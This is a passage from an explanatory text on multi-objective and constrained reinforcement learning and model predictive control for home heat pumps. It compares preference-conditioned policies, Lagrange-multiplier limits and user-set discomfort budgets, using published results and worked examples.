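De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring controllability separately for each objective. They run the policy at 30 sets of weights, rank the runs once by the objective's weight and once by its return, and correlate the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means more weight always brings a higher return, and −1 means it always brings a lower one.

| Game | Correlations for the three objectives | Hypervolume, conditioned policy | Hypervolume, ordinary policy |
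|---|---|---|---|
| *Tetris* | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| *Snake* | 0.96, −0.16, −0.66 | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| MOBA (a team battle game) | 0.74, 0.52, 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.33 |

The ordinary policy had a higher hypervolume in two of the three games, although it ignores the weights. The correlations also show that the conditioned policy failed in *Snake*, where giving one objective more weight usually lowered that objective's return.

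A policy that was truly the best at every weight could not behave that way. To see this for a heat pump, take two weights on discomfort, a and b, with b larger. Let their best policies have energy totals E_a and E_b and discomfort totals D_a and D_b. Each policy has the lowest cost at its own weight, so

E_a + aD_a ≤ E_b + aD_b

E_b + bD_b ≤ E_a + bD_a

Adding the two inequalities gives (b − a)(D_b − D_a) ≤ 0, so with the best policy for each weight, discomfort can't rise when its weight does. The same argument works with more terms if the other weights stay in proportion to one another. The policy in *Snake* was therefore almost certainly far from the best at some weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with that reward's design.

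Results on the two-objective Hopper are independent evidence that standard scores can mislead. When Yang and colleagues trained further on the best recordings, hypervolume rose from 2.01 to 2.08 while the alignment score fell from 0.92 to 0.56. A designer who watched only hypervolume would have thought the policy had improved.

Rank correlation ignores the size of each change, so a slider that moved the room temperature by a hundredth of a degree per notch could score a perfect 1. A designer should also space the slider's positions by their effects on the house. If a slider for the Brussels house ran evenly from w = 0.02 to w = 2, four-fifths of its travel would lie above 0.4, where energy use hardly changes.

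### Limits and the Lagrange multiplier

A limit like "no more than five degree-hours of discomfort a week" is easier to check than a weight like "0.3 for comfort". A designer can train for such a limit using a constrained Markov decision process. The policy maximises one return (e.g. energy saved) while keeping the expected total of another quantity (e.g. discomfort) at or below a limit d.

The usual training method adds discomfort to the reward with a weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts that weight as it goes:

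new λ = old λ + step size × (estimated discomfort − d)

The program also keeps the weight λ between zero and a cap. If the discomfort limit d is 5, the estimated discomfort is 8 and the step size is 0.1, λ rises by 0.3. If the estimate then drops to 4, λ falls by 0.1. Once λ settles, it is the weight that just achieves the limit, so the user can set the limit directly and leave the weight to be found in training.

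The limit applies to average discomfort, so a controller could meet it with one terrible week and nine perfect ones. With discounting, later discomfort also counts less. The limit is fixed during training, so changing it means retraining the policy unless the policy takes the limit as an input.

Liebeskind and colleagues tested the strictest limit, no discomfort at all, and compared it with the largest ordinary weight.

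| Controller | Energy, kWh per square metre | Discomfort, degree-hours |
|---|---|---|
| MPC, w = 2 | 2.16 | 6.47 |
| MPC, hard limit | 2.30 | 4.34 |
| SAC, w = 2 | 2.11 | 13.06 |
| SAC, hard limit | 2.81 | 7.49 |
| DDPG, w = 2 | 2.13 | 14.29 |
| DDPG, hard limit | 2.76 | 12.65 |

The hard limit increased energy use by 7 per cent with MPC and by about 30 per cent with the learned policies. Every controller still broke the limit, but some violations were unavoidable because a test could begin with the house outside the comfort band and the house has no cooling.

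Discomfort can't be negative, so with d = 0 the multiplier can never fall, and it ended at its cap of 100 in all ten training runs. The "hard" limit had become an ordinary weight, 50 times the largest in the earlier comparison, and a different cap would have given a different energy bill. MPC used a weight of 1,000, high enough to satisfy the limit exactly whenever that is possible under its model. Raising that weight from 100 to 1,000 changed energy use by only 0.7 per cent.

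Moving from w = 2 to the hard limit took about 13 kWh of extra energy for each degree-hour of discomfort avoided with MPC, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG. A household with w = 2 values avoiding a degree-hour at 8 kWh, so even that household would be worse off under the hard limit. Ordinary MPC at w = 2 used less energy and caused less discomfort than either learned policy under the hard limit, so it would be better for everyone. Setting the allowed discomfort, d, above zero would let the multiplier settle, but the user would then have to choose d.

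### A budget for discomfort

Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, let the user make that decision before the controller starts. A Kelvin-hour is the same as a degree-hour. The user sets an average budget per quarter-hour, and the controller keeps a running account:

new balance = old balance + budget − discomfort

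With Shi and Jones's settings, each unused degree-hour loosens the temperature limits by one degree, up to a maximum. The controller subtracts a safety margin for errors in its model and forecasts.

For example, a budget of 0.02 degree-hours per quarter-hour allows about 1.9 degree-hours a day. If the lower limit is 21 °C, the margin is 0.2 degrees and the balance is zero, the controller plans to stay above 21.2 °C. If the balance grows to 0.7, it plans to stay above 20.5 °C. An hour at that temperature uses half a degree-hour, and the planned minimum rises to about 20.9 °C. The controller keeps making this correction while it runs in the house, whereas a multiplier fixed in training would stay the same.

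Shi and Jones tested the method on the Brussels house over its coldest fortnight, with imperfect forecasts and a comfort band of 21 to 25 °C when the family was at home. With discomfort budgets of 0.02 and 0.05, average discomfort was 0.0198 and 0.0496. Results were similar with four kinds of prediction model. With the noisiest measurements and worst forecasts, average discomfort reached only 0.043 under the larger budget. Adjusting an ordinary MPC weight could also produce an average of about 0.02, but only by trial and error, and much more of the discomfort came early in the test.

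In a simulated flat in Milan, two rooms shared a heat pump but had separate budgets. With budgets of 0.02 and 0.05, the results were 0.0194 and 0.0491. Separate budgets could help two people who disagree about temperature if they spend their time in different rooms, but not when they are in the same room.

The team then ran the controller for three six-day periods in an occupied house in Switzerland.

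| Dates in 2026 | Budget | Average discomfort | Outdoor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–28 March | 0.015 | 0.0145 | 6.3 °C |
| 11–17 May | 0.030 | 0.0278 | 9.7 °C |
| 13–19 April | 0.050 | 0.0284 | 12.6 °C |

The April test used little more than half its budget because the weather was mild. The heating was almost off for the last three days, and the house still didn't get very cold. The difference in weather also means that energy use can't be compared. Residents helped to define comfort, including a lower minimum temperature on sunny days, but Shi and Jones report only temperatures, not how satisfied the residents were with each budget.

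A discomfort budget also doesn't tell users how much energy they save by accepting more discomfort. In the Brussels simulation, raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.05 added about 40 degree-hours of discomfort over two weeks and saved about 15 kWh, or roughly 0.4 kWh per degree-hour. A resident who would willingly use 1 kWh to avoid a degree-hour of discomfort would be worse off with the larger budget, even though the controller followed it almost exactly.

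### When the user's concern has no setting

If the reward terms of a preference-conditioned policy cover only energy and discomfort, none of its settings directly represents a resident's request for a quiet compressor at night. The earlier slider between cost and comfort has the same limitation.

A library with successor features can do a little better if the designer recorded each policy's noise. The controller can then give noise a weight and favour quieter actions. But every policy was trained with a noise weight of zero, so the library may not contain one that heats the house early and then stays quiet. For the same reason, the distance in the bound is at least as large as the weight this resident puts on noise.

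MPC is more flexible here, because its model already includes the compressor's power. An engineer can add a night-time penalty or forbid the compressor from running after eleven, and the next plan will heat the floor beforehand. The same ban would keep the compressor off under a learned policy, but the policy might still rely on heating at night and leave the kitchen cold in the morning. But MPC needs a model of whatever the user cares about, so it can't plan for a less clammy bedroom if its model leaves out humidity.

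Limits can also miss some of what users care about. In the Swiss house, only temperatures below the lower limit counted as discomfort, so overheating a room did not count against the budget.

Free text can make it harder to notice that the designer left out something users want. Saad Saoud and colleagues mention residents who want to keep some battery charge for a power cut, but none of EVLA's five instruction types covers this. A network trained on those five would still return a schedule if a resident asked for such a reserve, and the resident might not discover the problem until the power failed. Mu and colleagues' approach could help with concerns that are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula, since people could compare recordings for quietness alone, but the designer would still have to know to include a term for quietness.

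### When users don't know their weights

A policy that accepts any preference weight is of little use to residents who can't say what weight they want. Most Ontario households never moved their thermostat's slider, and in such homes the default determines the trade-off. If the designer guessed the default, a preference-conditioned policy behaves much like an ordinary policy with the same guess built in.

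The device could instead show the consequences of each setting. A controller that predicts energy and discomfort separately can convert them into an expected bill and a number of cool hours for each setting. The resident can then choose the combination they prefer without seeing any weights, and the controller can infer a range of weights that would explain the choice. The predictions have to be accurate for that house, and terms the resident can't easily picture, such as compressor wear, still need a sensible default.

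Users' answers to comparisons can also supply the weights. The resident in the earlier example who preferred the warm day seven times out of ten had an estimated w of 0.34. A conditioned policy could use that estimate immediately and a revised one after the next few answers. With MPC, someone would first have to check that 0.34 produces the right behaviour, because the Brussels controller worked better for some users at a weight other than their own.

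A limit is easier to state than a weight, but people may not know what they would accept until they have lived with it. Most people would find "about two hours a day at one degree too cool" easier to understand than 0.02 Kelvin-hours per step. A resident who sees that the next setting up would save about 1 kWh a day but add nearly three degree-hours of discomfort can decide whether the saving is worth it.
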